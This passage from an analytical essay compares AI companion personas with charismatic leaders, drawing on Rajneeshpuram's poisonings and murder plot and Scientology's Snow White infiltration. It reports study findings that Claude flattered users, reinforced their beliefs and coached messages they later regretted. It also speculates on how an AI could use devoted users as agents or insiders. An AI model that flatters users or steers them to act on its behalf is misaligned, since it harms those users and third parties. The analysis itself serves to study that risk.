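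Users of an AI companion can face a similar crisis whenever the company updates or retires a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who prepared for the loss with memory documents, shared journals and "verification handshakes", exchanges meant to confirm that the same persona had returned. These users were looking for signs that would identify a successor. A persona that helps to write its own memory document comes close to naming its own successor. The company's approach resembles passing authority through an office, since it puts a new model behind the same name and expects users to carry on. This may work for many of them, because the study found that the vast majority of attachment was to the AI system itself and only a small part was to a constructed character with its own name and history.

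In human successions, disciples also have something to gain. According to the Substack essay *Depersonalized Charisma in Institutional History*, Weber thought their interests did more to transform charisma than the followers' wish to preserve it. Disciples want to take over the leader's powers, decide who may join and keep the income that his influence brings in. A single user's relationship with a persona involves no such disciples. The company has comparable interests, including an income to protect, but it may not want to preserve the persona the user loves.

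A human leader's successor can disappoint the followers or make demands of his own. But a user who writes an AI persona's memory file decides what the persona was like and what it wanted, and can leave out anything unwelcome.

### Does the persona lead or follow?

A persona that adapts to each user in this way may be following the user rather than leading. Much of *Who's in Charge?* supports that view. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by flattering them and agreeing with what they already thought, and it seldom invented anything outright. Most of these users sought validation and built on what they received. When Claude made moral judgements, users had nearly always asked for them. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. By Weber's standard this is a follower's behaviour, because the user sets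 the direction, though the persona can still do great damage by agreeing with a deluded user.

The usual reply is that human leaders also court their followers' favor. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charismatic authority comes more from followers' recognition than from any magnetism in the leader, and that Weber himself saw it this way. The political scientist Cedric Robinson went further. According to Zadeh, he held that the charismatic figure is wholly subordinate to the followers, who project their hopes and suffering onto him and abandon him if he stops expressing them. Pieter Jelles Troelstra, a Dutch socialist leader, described moments in his speeches when he wondered whether he or the crowd was speaking. In a 2022 study that Zadeh also cites, people with long-standing friendships with the companion chatbot Replika described it as "a part of themselves or as a mirror".

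This reply shows that a charismatic leader can tell people what they want to hear, but a crowd still differs from a single user. A speaker who reflects a crowd has to give everyone the same speech, so each listener hears some things that other people wanted and sees those people cheering. A follower can therefore end up committed to aims he did not have when he arrived. A companion that reflects a single user has no other followers' wishes to pass on. In Weber's account, the leader depends on recognition but also makes new demands, and Robinson's view leaves out the demands.

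Claude did not always follow the user's lead. In a cluster about troubled marriages, some users expressed mixed feelings or tried to add context in their spouse's favour, and Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were minimising abuse. It had accepted the user's original complaint and then resisted when the user had second thoughts. In another cluster, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. The study also found about 50 instances of people sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, with comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". They would not have felt that regret if Claude had only reflected their own views back to them. Claude chose the steps, but these users had chosen the goal, which was mostly to win or keep another person's affection.

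To hold charismatic authority in the full sense, the persona would also have to ask for something that the user was reluctant to do and that served some purpose besides the user's own. The user would then have to do it because the persona had asked. A leader who begins by agreeing with people may be well placed to make such a request later. *Who's in Charge?* examined each conversation in isolation, so it could not have detected that sequence if it took place over several months.

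## How did Rajneesh's lieutenants turn devotion into operations?

Rajneesh's followers did many things that served his purposes more than their own. They gave money, worked without pay, entered sham marriages and, in a few cases, committed serious crimes. But he did not speak in public from 1981 until late 1984, and in those years most followers learned what he wanted from his secretary, Sheela, and the small group around her.

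### Land, labour and a town council

In the 1970s Rajneesh ran an ashram, or religious community, in Poona (now Pune), India, that attracted many Western followers. Its leaders wanted a larger site, but they clashed with Indian officials and began looking abroad. In 1981 the Rajneesh Foundation bought the Big Muddy Ranch, an isolated property of about 64,000 acres near the small town of Antelope, Oregon, according to Pacific University's *From India to Oregon*. It paid $5.75 million, according to a 1994 chronology in The Oregonian, the Portland newspaper that investigated the group for years.

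Much of the money behind the Oregon project came from followers. A 1985 newspaper investigation, which Longform's *Rajneeshees* summarises, described a worldwide financial operation that sent millions of dollars to the ranch. It also described techniques, some of them "strong-armed", for getting cash, property and jewellery from followers. One follower, Helen Byron, lent the community money, left, and sued to get it back. A jury awarded her $1.7 million, including punitive damages.

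Followers also supplied the labour. Offbeat Oregon, a local history column, describes them as paying to be there while working all day as volunteers. In Kanter's terms this was investment, so it probably strengthened their commitment as they built the city. *United States v. Croft* (Canby, 1997), an appeal judgment in a later conspiracy case, puts the city's population at about 4,000 at its height and attendance at the annual festivals at 10,000 to 15,000. Other accounts give a population of 7,000.

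Oregon's land-use laws restricted building on farmland but were looser for cities, so in May 1982 the Rajneeshees incorporated about 2,000 acres of the ranch as the city of Rajneeshpuram. The city soon had its own armed police force. Rajneeshees had also been moving into the town of Antelope. Residents tried to dissolve the town government before the newcomers could win control of it, but the newcomers already had enough votes to defeat the proposal. The new majority renamed the town Rajneesh, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia. Taking over Antelope required no crime, because in a place that small, a few dozen loyal people who move in and register can outvote everyone else.

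Oregon's attorney general, Dave Frohnmayer, sued in 1983, arguing that the city of Rajneeshpuram breached the separation of church and state because it was closed to non-followers. A federal judge agreed in December 1985. The Oregon Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that the city's incorporation had been legal, but by then the community had collapsed.

Immigration law was another obstacle, because many followers were foreigners on tourist visas. The Oregonian reports that, under Rajneesh and Sheela's direction, more than 400 of them applied for citizenship based on sham marriages to Americans. No court established that figure, but Rajneesh and several other members later pleaded guilty to immigration offences.

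### The 1984 county election

Wasco County officials delayed or refused permission for some of the commune's buildings, including a hospital. The commune's leaders treated any resistance as religious discrimination, according to Cult Education Institute's *Thwarted Rajneeshee leaders attack enemies, neighbors with poison*, a reprint of part of The Oregonian's 2011 series. *Rajneeshees in Oregon* (2011), on the follower-run site Osho News, told readers to expect a "biased, superficial look-back" from that series.

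According to the Cult Education Institute's *Rajneeshee leaders take revenge on The Dalles with poison, homeless*, the election plan began when Sheela told her inner circle that Rajneesh was fed up with the county and wanted his people to win a seat on its board of commissioners, or even control the board. The inner circle worked out how to do this. One follower hid her links to the ranch and moved to The Dalles, the county seat, intending to run for office. Others began bringing in new voters and trying to keep existing ones at home.

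To bring in voters, Rajneesh's lieutenants chartered buses on Sheela's credit card and collected more than 3,000 homeless people from cities across the country, promising food, beer and rest. The commune called this charity but required the new arrivals to register to vote. Many of them had serious mental health problems. Fights broke out, and the organisers secretly gave some of the guests a powerful tranquilliser. In October, amid accusations of voter fraud, the commune began expelling them, and hundreds ended up without money on the streets of Portland and nearby towns. Unlike the followers whose votes had taken over Antelope, the homeless people had come for a meal and a bed, and the organisers could not control them even until election day.

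The other half of the plan was to make local people too ill to vote. In August two county commissioners visited the ranch and drank water that members had contaminated with salmonella. One of them, William Hulse, spent four days in hospital. When he publicly accused the Rajneeshees, a spokesperson wrote to him that the water had been "a simple act of human kindness".

Several weeks later, hundreds of people in The Dalles fell ill. Török, Tauxe and colleagues report in *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* (1997) that at least 45 of the 751 patients went to hospital. The investigators found that almost all the patients had eaten or worked in local restaurants, and ten of the town's 38 restaurants accounted for most of the cases. Eight of those ten had salad bars, compared with three of the other 28. Reports of illness fell sharply after the health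 department closed every salad bar in town.

Other findings did not fit an ordinary outbreak. The contaminated food varied by restaurant, and the affected restaurants had no common supplier or water system. Two of them also served salads from the same sources at private banquets, but none of the banquet guests fell ill.

The investigators considered sabotage early on but rejected it because nobody had claimed responsibility, they saw no motive with the election still weeks away, and they expected a saboteur to strike once rather than take the risk repeatedly. Commune members later testified that the September attacks were a trial for election day. In October 1985, officials searched the commune's medical laboratory and found a bacterial culture, bought before the outbreak, that matched the strain from the patients. Török and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiology can show how contamination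 probably happened but cannot establish a motive, so the case against the commune needed the testimony as well as the culture.

Some of the people who helped with the poisonings didn't know what they were helping with. One follower drove a poisoner from restaurant to restaurant without knowing why she was stopping. Another went out to lunch with Ma Anand Puja, who ran the commune's medical operations, and was horrified to see her poison the salad bar. Only a few people at the centre had to accept the crime, because the others were used to doing as they were asked.

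### Wiretaps and the plot against Charles Turner

Sheela's circle also spied on the community itself. The Oregonian reports that the bugging began in January 1984, when Sheela feared both the police and dissident followers. Her people monitored at least 36 telephones, including public pay phones, and hid microphones in cabins, workplaces and hotel rooms, at a cost of about $100,000 a month. Twenty-five people had pleaded guilty to the eavesdropping or were under indictment for it by the end of 1985. The newspaper also reports that in January 1985 members of her group, on her orders, burgled the county courthouse and set fire to the planning office.

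The plot to murder Charles Turner, the United States Attorney for Oregon, grew out of the legal pressure on the commune. Federal authorities were investigating the sham marriages, and Sheela told her department heads that the Byron verdict had convinced her the community would never get a fair trial in Oregon. According to Canby, she told a later meeting that they would have to assassinate certain enemies, including Turner. Susan Hagan, who ran construction and the security force, then urged the others to support Sheela. Hagan said she would run the meeting "so that everyone knows that Sheela isn't forcing us to this". Witnesses said Hagan later counted who was in and who was out.

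Hagan's speech, if the witnesses reported it accurately, turned one woman's proposal into a decision that each person present had made. Anyone who stayed and agreed would find it harder to say afterwards that they had only followed orders. The speech also meant that people would have to refuse in front of those they lived and worked with.

Some of the conspirators bought handguns and others watched Turner, but nobody attacked him. One plotter eventually threw the guns into a lake. The Oregonian reports that the authorities suspected Sheela's preoccupation with rivals inside the commune had saved Turner's life. In July 1985 one of her allies, Jane Stork, stabbed Rajneesh's physician, Swami Devaraj, with a syringe during a festival and nearly killed him.

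A jury convicted Hagan and Sally-Anne Croft, the head of finance, of conspiring to murder Turner. Both disputed much of the prosecution's account. The prosecution's five main witnesses were former members who had made deals for immunity or lenient treatment, and one had been unable to remember part of the story for three years before recovering the memory. Stork, who remained in Germany, denied that either woman was at the meeting where the plot began. The appeals court upheld the convictions, but it had to decide whether a reasonable jury could have believed the witnesses, and it took the prosecution's version of events as given.

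Canby's judgment and the newspaper accounts record these outcomes for the people closest to the events:

| Person | Position | Outcome in court | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneesh | Leader | Pleaded guilty to two immigration felonies | Suspended prison sentence on condition that he left the country; $400,000 in fines and costs |
| Sheela | Secretary | Pleaded guilty to crimes including attempted murder, assault, wiretapping and the salmonella poisoning | Served 29 months |
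| Jane Stork | Ally of Sheela | Pleaded guilty to the attempted murder of Devaraj | Ten years, of which she served 20 months |
| Sally-Anne Croft | Head of finance | Convicted by a jury of conspiring to murder Turner | Five years |
| Susan Hagan | Head of construction and security | Convicted by a jury of conspiring to murder Turner | Five years |
| David Knapp | Mayor | Pleaded guilty to making false statements | Two years |
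| Ava Avalos | Handled Rajneesh's correspondence | Testified for the prosecution | Immunity |

A grand jury indicted Sheela for the Turner plot in 1990, after her release. By then she was living in Switzerland and the United States could not extradite her, so no American court tried her for the plot.

### What the inner circle did

Sheela's power came from controlling access to Rajneesh. Canby describes her as the person entrusted with "transmitting and executing" his orders, and one of her associates handled his letters. While Rajneesh was silent in public, ordinary followers who doubted an instruction could not easily check it with him. According to The Oregonian, Devaraj was attacked because he could still reach Rajneesh without going through Sheela, and she feared he would use this access to have his own wife replace her.

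The circle also worked out how to carry out Rajneesh's wishes. According to the 2011 account, he wanted influence over the county board, and the circle chose the candidate, the buses and the poison, and decided who would do each job. Below Sheela, department heads passed instructions down to people who checked their own decisions with them. One weapons expert testified that he ran "everything past the moms", meaning the women in charge.

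Much of the work was ordinary administration. Croft was an officer or director of nearly all the group's businesses, Hagan became president of the corporation that owned the ranch, and Knapp was mayor. The company and the city government each had properly appointed officials, but the same few people controlled both.

This arrangement also shielded Rajneesh. Other people gave the orders and had their names on the documents, so investigators who traced a crime up the chain of command reached Sheela first.

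### What did Rajneesh know?

Sheela resigned and left for Europe in mid-September 1985. Within days Rajneesh was summoning his followers, on average twice a day, to hear accusations against "Sheela and her fascist gang". The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported his claims that they had attempted four murders, bugged his bedroom and perhaps stolen as much as $55 million. He called the programme for homeless people a ruse to win an election. He presented himself as one of Sheela's victims and invited the authorities to investigate.

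Sheela later claimed that Rajneesh had ordered the bugging, saw enemies everywhere, and often took Valium and laughing gas. According to Cult Education Institute's *Ma Anand Sheela, Rajneeshees' public face, left Oregon*, when a reporter visited her in Switzerland years later, she spoke freely about her life until he asked about the murder plots and the arson.

Prosecutors never charged Rajneesh with the violence. At a bail hearing after his arrest in October 1985, the federal prosecutor Robert Weaver argued that the plots against Turner and Frohnmayer were meant to protect Rajneesh from indictment. The Los Angeles Times' *Assassination Plots on Guru’s Behalf Alleged* reports that Weaver conceded he could not link Rajneesh to the plots. Weaver argued that Rajneesh could be dangerous to release even if he had ordered nothing, because his followers would act on his behalf. Knapp, the former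 mayor, later gave Frohnmayer a detailed statement on how Rajneesh and Sheela had controlled the ranch.

Rajneesh and Sheela, the two main witnesses, both had reasons to lie. Rajneesh was facing a federal investigation and could blame someone who had left the country, while Sheela would look less guilty if she had been obeying orders. Several of his accusations turned out to be true, including those about the poisoning and the bugging. That doesn't show when he learned of the crimes, since people who stayed behind could have told him after she left.

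Rajneesh was certainly involved in the commune's worldly business. When its lawyers were losing the case over the city's legality, all of them went to his compound for guidance and he told them to fight on, according to Cult Education Institute's *Rajneeshee leaders see enemies everywhere as questions compound*. He also admitted immigration crimes, although in a plea bargain. He probably wanted political control of the county and took an interest in how the commune was fighting its opponents. None of this establishes that he ordered the poisoning or the plot against Turner, or knew of either in advance.

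### Working towards a leader

In *Working Towards the Führer*, the historian Ian Kershaw (1993) tried to explain why the Nazi regime became steadily more radical even though Hitler disliked paperwork, avoided committees and often gave only vague spoken instructions. The title is his name for one way that subordinates can commit crimes for a leader without an order. The crimes at Rajneeshpuram were far smaller in scale, but they also raise the question of how subordinates came to commit them.

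Kershaw took the phrase from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a Nazi official. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly dictate everything from above, and that everyone had a duty to "work towards" him along the lines he would wish. Those who guessed correctly could expect official approval later. Kershaw describes three functions that Hitler served. As a unifier, he gave rival factions a common aim vague enough for all to accept. As an activator, he prompted people to start projects in his name. As an enabler, he gave implicit backing to anything that seemed to further his aims, however inhumane.

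In 1942 Arthur Greiser, the Nazi governor of a region of occupied Poland, proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Others objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret and thought Hitler should decide. Greiser replied that he didn't believe Hitler needed to be asked again, because Hitler had already told him to use his own judgement about the Jews. He was treating permission for one atrocity as permission for another. Greiser was also competing with a neighbouring governor to be the first to report that his territory was fully German.

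The election plan at Rajneeshpuram fits this pattern well, if the 2011 account is right. Rajneesh expressed a wish, and his subordinates chose increasingly extreme ways to fulfil it, knowing they could expect his favour if they succeeded. The attack on Devaraj fits less easily. If Sheela was protecting her position, as The Oregonian says, she was working for herself. Offbeat Oregon instead attributes the attack to a rumour that Rajneesh had asked Devaraj for a suicide pill, in which case she may have thought she was saving Rajneesh's life.

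Kershaw describes many officials and agencies competing to interpret Hitler's wishes, whereas at Rajneeshpuram one woman did most of the interpreting. She could have exaggerated or invented Rajneesh's wishes, and followers who trusted her would have worked towards things he did not want.

Kershaw's idea still leaves the leader responsible. Hitler set the tone in speeches and expressly approved the pogrom of November 1938, which Goebbels had instigated. Kershaw argues that Hitler stayed out of disputes partly to protect an image of infallibility. Such a habit can give a leader deniability even if that isn't its purpose, so it is hard to tell from subordinates' actions whether a leader was careful or ignorant.

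### Who would do this work for an AI?

Some of Sheela's work would be unnecessary for an AI persona. A user can ask the persona for instructions at any hour without going through a secretary, although the company that runs the model can change the answers or cut off access. The model can also do much of the planning. Drafting a budget, a letter to a planning office or a company's founding documents is routine for current language models.

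The user would do most of the interpreting. Some users in *Who's in Charge?* called themselves "Keeper", but a persona's claim that it needs a keeper doesn't specify what a keeper should do. Someone who fills in the rest, and perhaps spends money or confronts a critic on the persona's behalf, is working towards it in Kershaw's sense. Greiser had colleagues who thought somebody should check with Hitler, but the user may have nobody to suggest a check. If they ask the chatbot whether they did right, and it tends to agree with its users, it may well say yes, which would make it an enabler of actions it never proposed.

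On the other hand, a lone user has little to gain from guessing the persona's wishes. Greiser had a career and a rival, and Sheela had a position to defend. A persona can praise the user but can't give them a position, and the user has no rivals to outdo. So the user may feel less pressure to go to extremes, although there is also less to stop a user who does.

The lieutenants' work would be hardest for a chatbot to take over where it required a legal person. A chatbot cannot own a ranch, marry or vote, so people have to do these things in their own names. The number of people needed depends on the project. One devoted user with savings could buy land or set up a company on a persona's advice. Each sham marriage took two people, and taking over Antelope took enough residents to win a vote. A persona that has persuaded one person cannot gain a council majority unless it, or someone else, can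 get other users to move to the same town.

Money can replace devotion for some of this work. A user with enough money could hire a builder or an accountant who doesn't believe in the client. But hired help has limits when the work is illegal or depends on loyalty, as the organisers found with the people they bused in.

A user who broke the law for a persona would face punishment personally, as Sheela's circle did, but it might be easier to find out what the persona had asked for. The dispute over what Rajneesh asked for relies heavily on interested parties' accounts of private conversations. A chatbot's conversations are usually in writing, and if the text survives, a court could check whether the chatbot made a request or the user inferred one. The court would still have to decide whether a vague remark was a hint.

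Someone who holds property for a persona can decide to keep it. When Rajneesh accused Sheela of leaving with the commune's money, he could tell two thousand followers and call in the police. If an AI persona had only one follower and that follower kept the property, the persona could complain only to that follower.

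## How did Scientologists infiltrate government offices?

Investigators at Rajneeshpuram had to rely largely on people's memories of conversations to work out who had ordered what. The Guardian's Office, by contrast, kept written records of nearly everything it did, including its burglaries, and the FBI seized them in July 1977. Two years later, federal prosecutors and nine defendants, including Mary Sue Hubbard, agreed on the *Stipulation of Evidence*, a statement of nearly 300 pages that replaced a contested trial.

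Much of the document follows the recollections of Michael Meisner, who ran the operation in Washington and later surrendered to the FBI. The defendants accepted his account, the seized papers support most of it, and a handwriting expert matched many of the signatures and initials. This corroboration matters because a witness in his position might shift blame onto his superiors. The document is a less useful guide to the size of the campaign because prosecutors built the case around crimes in Washington.

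### An office with a rulebook

The church's lawyers gave its own account of the Guardian's Office in memoranda they sent to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 1992. Yingling (2002) later submitted these to a Florida court in *Affidavit of Monique E. Yingling*. According to this account, the church set up the office in March 1966 because legal disputes and other outside business were taking up its leaders' time. Mary Sue Hubbard was the first Guardian. In 1969 she was promoted to Controller, and Jane Kember replaced her.

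Kember ran the office from a manor house in Sussex, England. Its American headquarters was in Los Angeles, and it had local offices in Washington and about thirty other cities. Each office had bureaus for information, public relations, law, finance and social programmes. The Information Bureau, called the Intelligence Bureau until July 1973, did the spying. Local officials reported to the Los Angeles headquarters, which reported to Kember. Kember reported to Mary Sue Hubbard, who reported to her husband.

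The office could quickly turn a believer into an intelligence officer, as it did with Meisner. A friend introduced him to Scientology in 1970, when he was a student in Illinois, and within months he had left university to work for it. The office recruited him in 1973 and sent him to Los Angeles for about three months of training. He learned to run agents, watch people and steal documents. He also took courses on writing reports and spent three weeks filing. By January 1974 he was in charge of all intelligence work in Washington.

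The clerical training mattered because the office ran on written orders, called directives, that let its leaders instruct followers at a distance. The highest kind, a Guardian Order, set out a purpose, an "ideal scene" to bring about and a numbered list of targets, each assigned to a named post. Only Hubbard, his wife and Kember could issue one. Every document listed the posts it had to pass through, and officials at those posts initialled it. Anyone who wanted to do something new had to submit "completed staff work", a request that described the problem, gave the supporting facts and ended with one line for approval and one for refusal. An official who initialled such a request was approving the plan as well as confirming that he had read it.

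These rules left less to guess than Sheela's reports of what Rajneesh wanted, but superiors still often named the result and let others choose the method. In November 1973 Kember wrote to the head of the American office that the Washington branch of Interpol, the international police organisation, probably had a file on Hubbard. She told him to get it and added, "I leave you to work out how".

### What the orders asked for

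Hubbard wrote the programme that gave the operation its name, and it was issued in 1973 as Guardian Order 732. Several Mediterranean countries had closed their ports to the Apollo, a ship that housed the church's senior management, and Hubbard blamed British and American officials for spreading false reports. He told followers to sue in every country concerned and then go to the United Nations, while "uprooting and cancelling" files containing such reports wherever they found them. The programme's stated goal was for all false and secret files to be brought to light and "legally expunged".

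The church has always defended the programme by pointing to the word "legally" in it. In 1985 an Ontario judge read the programme and found that a police officer had made errors of judgement in describing it as a call for illegal acts. The church's grievance also had some basis. That year a Lisbon court awarded damages to the company that owned the Apollo for a 1974 attack in Madeira, when a crowd stoned the ship over a false rumour that it belonged to the CIA.

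Guardian Order 1361, which Kember issued on 21 October 1974, explicitly called for infiltration. Its tenth target was to get an agent into the Washington headquarters of the IRS at once and obtain the files on Hubbard and Scientology. Its sixteenth and seventeenth targets were to find out who handled Scientology in the Justice Department's Tax Division, then infiltrate those offices and take their files too. Other targets covered the IRS in Los Angeles and London. The order also called for a "suitable cover" story so that the public relations staff could use the stolen papers against critics without revealing their source.

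At the time, the IRS was disputing whether several Scientology churches should be tax-exempt. Mary Sue Hubbard's strategy, set in May 1975, was to "use any method at our disposal" to win the dispute and to delay for years if necessary.

The church told the IRS in 1992 that it did not believe the office had ever used the name "Snow White" for infiltration, though it conceded that someone might have misused the term. The seized papers cast doubt on this. An order of June 1975 headed "Snow White Confidential" called for staff to use "infiltrators or clandestine agents" to get at Interpol's records. In March 1976 an official proposed a "Snow White Subprogram" to place agents in government jobs, and Mary Sue Hubbard approved it, writing that it "aligns with what Bur I. has been doing beautifully". L. Ron Hubbard's text may have asked only for lawful action, but the people who carried out his programme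 also used its name for burglary.

### A clerk typist at the IRS

In the late summer of 1974, Cindy Raymond, who was in charge of collecting documents for the American office, instructed Meisner and his deputy, Mitchell Hermann, to find an agent. They interviewed Scientologists in Washington for several weeks but found nobody suitable. In September Raymond told Meisner that she had chosen Gerald Wolfe, who arrived in Washington the next month. An IRS hiring freeze delayed his appointment, but he got past it and started work there as a clerk typist on 18 November.

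By then the office had bugged the IRS. The church's lawyers had learned that senior tax officials would meet on 1 November to discuss Scientology. An officer flew in from Los Angeles with a hidden transmitter, and Hermann planted it in the conference room that morning. The two men recorded the meeting from a parked car. Duke Snider, who then headed the Information Bureau in the United States, sent a coded transcript to England with a warning about new federal laws against such bugging and "a strong post-Watergate Judicial climate".

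Wolfe apparently needed some persuading that he could do what the office wanted. To show him how easy it was, Meisner and Hermann stayed in the IRS building after hours in December, took a file on Scientology, copied it and returned it the next day. Wolfe then began copying files on evenings and weekends. He used IRS photocopiers, put the originals back and gave Meisner the copies, often in a restaurant in Virginia. On three Saturdays in May 1975 he used his IRS pass to get into the Tax Division and copied twelve files, including government lawyers' notes on how they planned to fight Scientology in court.

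In the first five months of 1975 he took a stack of documents about ten feet high. Meisner summarised each batch for officials in Los Angeles and sent a copy to Mary Sue Hubbard, but could not keep up. In May Gregory Willardson, a senior official in Los Angeles, reported a backlog of about 15,000 documents and asked for money to have them read, copied and filed.

Willardson also devised the cover story. Under "Project Horn", Wolfe was to steal files about other organisations and blank IRS stationery, so that a leak would look like the work of a disgruntled tax official. Wolfe took papers on Bob Jones University, a Christian college in South Carolina, and on the Unification Church.

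None of these people could plausibly claim to have misunderstood the law. That same month, Willardson and his colleagues looked up how breaking and entering differs from unlawful entry. He reported to England that the difference hardly mattered, because many of their most successful actions were second-degree burglary, a felony.

The office rewarded this work with praise and religious training. In September 1975 Willardson asked Kember to commend the staff who had handled the large number of documents. She agreed but asked him to keep the list confidential. In 1976 Hermann proposed giving Meisner three advanced courses in auditing, Scientology's central form of counselling, and drafted an award letter for L. Ron Hubbard to sign. Kember and her colleagues wrote "very well done" and "much love" on reports of theft. A believer could value a free course more than money, and the training tied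 the agent more closely to the church.

### An early warning system

From December 1975, the office also tried to find out about lawsuits and subpoenas against the Hubbards before anyone could serve them. Kember's order for an "early warning system" listed offices where agents should be in place, including those of federal prosecutors in Washington and Los Angeles. The order put into effect part of an earlier one from L. Ron Hubbard himself.

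Meisner thought the Justice Department would be a better place to gather information than the prosecutors' office in Washington. His superiors told him to submit a formal request, which they approved. Sharon Thomas, who was already spying on the Coast Guard, got a job at the department in February 1976 as a secretary in the unit that handled freedom of information cases. In several of those cases, Scientology was suing the government for its files. By June she had become secretary to the lawyer responsible for defending the government in those suits, as Meisner had hoped.

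The order's purpose became urgent on 14 April 1976. At a hearing in his chambers, with the church's lawyer present, a judge asked a government lawyer, Nathan Dodell, whether he had considered questioning Hubbard under oath. Dodell called it an interesting thought. Within two weeks Richard Weigand, the head of the Information Bureau in Los Angeles, had ordered his staff to watch Dodell and to collect information on the judge, preferably something that would get him removed from Scientology's cases.

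In May, Meisner and Wolfe twice entered Dodell's office in the federal courthouse at night. On the first visit they found the Interpol files that Kember had demanded two and a half years earlier. They went back on 11 June for Dodell's personal papers, because the Guardian's Office now wanted to force him out of his job. A suspicious night librarian called the FBI. Two agents questioned the men and let them go.

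### The cover-up and the convictions

Meisner flew to Los Angeles the next morning. Over the following days he, Weigand and Willardson wrote a false story for Wolfe to tell. In the story, Wolfe had met a law student called John Foster in a bar, and after a night of drinking the two had made themselves fake IRS passes as a joke. They had gone to the courthouse only for legal research. Wolfe was to let the FBI arrest him, tell this story and plead guilty, so that the investigation would end with him. They drilled him on it and sent him home. Meisner dyed his hair red and took another name.

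The FBI arrested Wolfe on 30 June. In August Thomas, who still worked at the Justice Department, overheard that there was a sealed warrant for Meisner and told the office. Weigand proposed hiding him in Europe, but Mary Sue Hubbard thought a large city would be safer. The office gave the FBI false handwriting samples, and Wolfe repeated the cover story to a grand jury in June 1977. The story collapsed later that month, when Meisner escaped his guards and went to the FBI.

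In July FBI agents searched church premises in Los Angeles and Washington. They found a letter from Raymond to Meisner with the instruction "SHRED WHEN FINISHED". One cabinet in Willardson's office held both the coded transcript of the bugged meeting and the key to the code. Prosecutors could also see who had approved what from the routing lists and initials that had helped officials control their agents.

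The judge convicted all nine defendants in 1979. He sentenced Mary Sue Hubbard to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and she served about a year. The other eight also received prison sentences. Britain extradited Kember and her head of intelligence, Morris Budlong, and a jury in Washington convicted them of burglary in 1980, which made eleven convictions in all.

Prosecutors named L. Ron Hubbard as an unindicted co-conspirator, meaning they believed he had joined the conspiracy but did not charge him. No court ever tested that claim. The agreed evidence describes him as overall supervisor of the Guardian's Office, and much of the spying was meant to protect him. But Kember's name is on the orders that called for infiltration, and Hubbard's wife regularly received summaries of the stolen papers. The evidence against Hubbard is stronger than the evidence against Rajneesh over the salmonella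 attack, because it includes a formal chain of command and at least one order of Hubbard's own. It does not show that he knew about any particular burglary.

### Scientology's account

The church says that the office had come to operate outside its control. According to the history that Yingling submitted, the office locked other staff out of its premises, its Intelligence Bureau kept secrets even from the other bureaus, and its leaders told fellow Scientologists that the prosecutions were another attack on their religion. Younger officials, including the church's later leader David Miscavige, began investigating in 1981. They forced Mary Sue Hubbard to resign that July and disbanded the office in 1982 and 1983. The church dismissed those who had committed crimes and barred them from its staff for life. It says L. Ron Hubbard did not learn what had happened until September 1981, and was shocked.

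The secrecy is believable, since even inside the office, fewer people handled Meisner's summaries after September 1975, for security. The dates are harder to accept. According to the same history, the investigators came across "startling" documents in June 1981 that showed the office's crimes, but Hubbard's wife and eight others had signed a detailed account of those crimes more than a year earlier. The church was also applying for tax exemption when it wrote this history, and needed to convince the IRS that the offenders were gone. The IRS granted the exemption in 1993.

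### Why so few people could take so much

The agreed evidence names only a handful of covert Snow White agents in Washington and does not support the claim in some accounts that there were as many as 5,000. The church's history puts the entire staff of the Guardian's Office, including accountants, at about 1,500 in 1981. Another common figure, 136 infiltrated agencies, seems to come from a list of agencies the office wanted to infiltrate, which Raymond compiled in July 1976, a month after Wolfe's arrest.

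A few agents were enough because they held such ordinary jobs. Wolfe had no authority to enter the offices he stole from, but a clerk with a valid pass using a photocopier in the evening looks like someone working late. His pass also got other people into the building. At another tax office, a cleaner unlocked a door for him and Meisner, and on a later visit she let them in because she recognised Meisner. The Guardian's Office could also take its time, and it let Thomas spend a year at the Coast Guard before moving her to a better position.

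The belief that their mission was under threat helps explain why Scientologists agreed to infiltrate government offices. According to the church's history, Kember later testified in Canada that she and Budlong had thought their religion's survival was at stake when they decided to use illegal methods. The stolen files probably strengthened this belief. They showed officials making plans against Scientology, as tax officials and government lawyers do in any dispute, but an agent could easily mistake that for persecution.

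The operation depended on paperwork, which let an official in Sussex direct a typist in Washington whom she may never have met. It also spread responsibility so widely that each person only had to initial someone else's plan. In Weber's terms, the office looks more like a bureaucracy than a circle of disciples, though it existed to protect a charismatic founder. When Weigand suggested in 1976 that one target of an order was no longer needed, his superior replied that only Kember could cancel it.

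### Would an AI need to place anyone?

The Guardian's Office had to find a believer and get him hired. Chatbots have so many users that some people attached to one almost certainly already work in tax offices, courts and technology companies. They could also pass on information without stealing anything, by pasting a work document into a conversation and asking for help with it.

A language model could also do much of the reading. Willardson's staff were struggling with 15,000 documents, which current models could summarise far faster. But Wolfe's thefts were useful because other people told him which lawyer's office to enter next and compared what he found with what Thomas and others had sent. A persona in one conversation ordinarily has no access to what another user has told the same model. A company that stores all its users' conversations could connect what different users said, and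 a misaligned system with the same access might too, though this is speculation.

Willing insiders may also be harder to find than the number of users suggests. Wolfe was already a Scientologist when he became a clerk, and he took the job for the church's sake. A user attached to an AI already has a career and colleagues, and perhaps some loyalty to the employer. Meisner interviewed even committed Scientologists in Washington for weeks without finding one he could use.

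The best-known example of an employee acting for an AI is Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google. In 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased Google language model, for biased or hateful output. He came to believe that it was sentient, which he said he had concluded as a priest rather than as a scientist. After his managers rejected his case, he invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, saying it had asked him to find one, and gave documents to the office of a United States senator. In June 2022 he published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google suspended him for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him that July, saying it had reviewed his claims and found them baseless.

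Lemoine went further than most of the devoted users described so far. He did what he believed the system wanted and lost his job over it. If LaMDA did ask for a lawyer, his case comes close to meeting the test for charismatic authority, in which the follower acts because the leader has asked. But it is unclear how much of the request began with him. In the published conversation, he told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and it agreed. A model trained to continue a conversation plausibly would probably have agreed with the opposite suggestion too, so Lemoine may have largely supplied the wishes he acted on.

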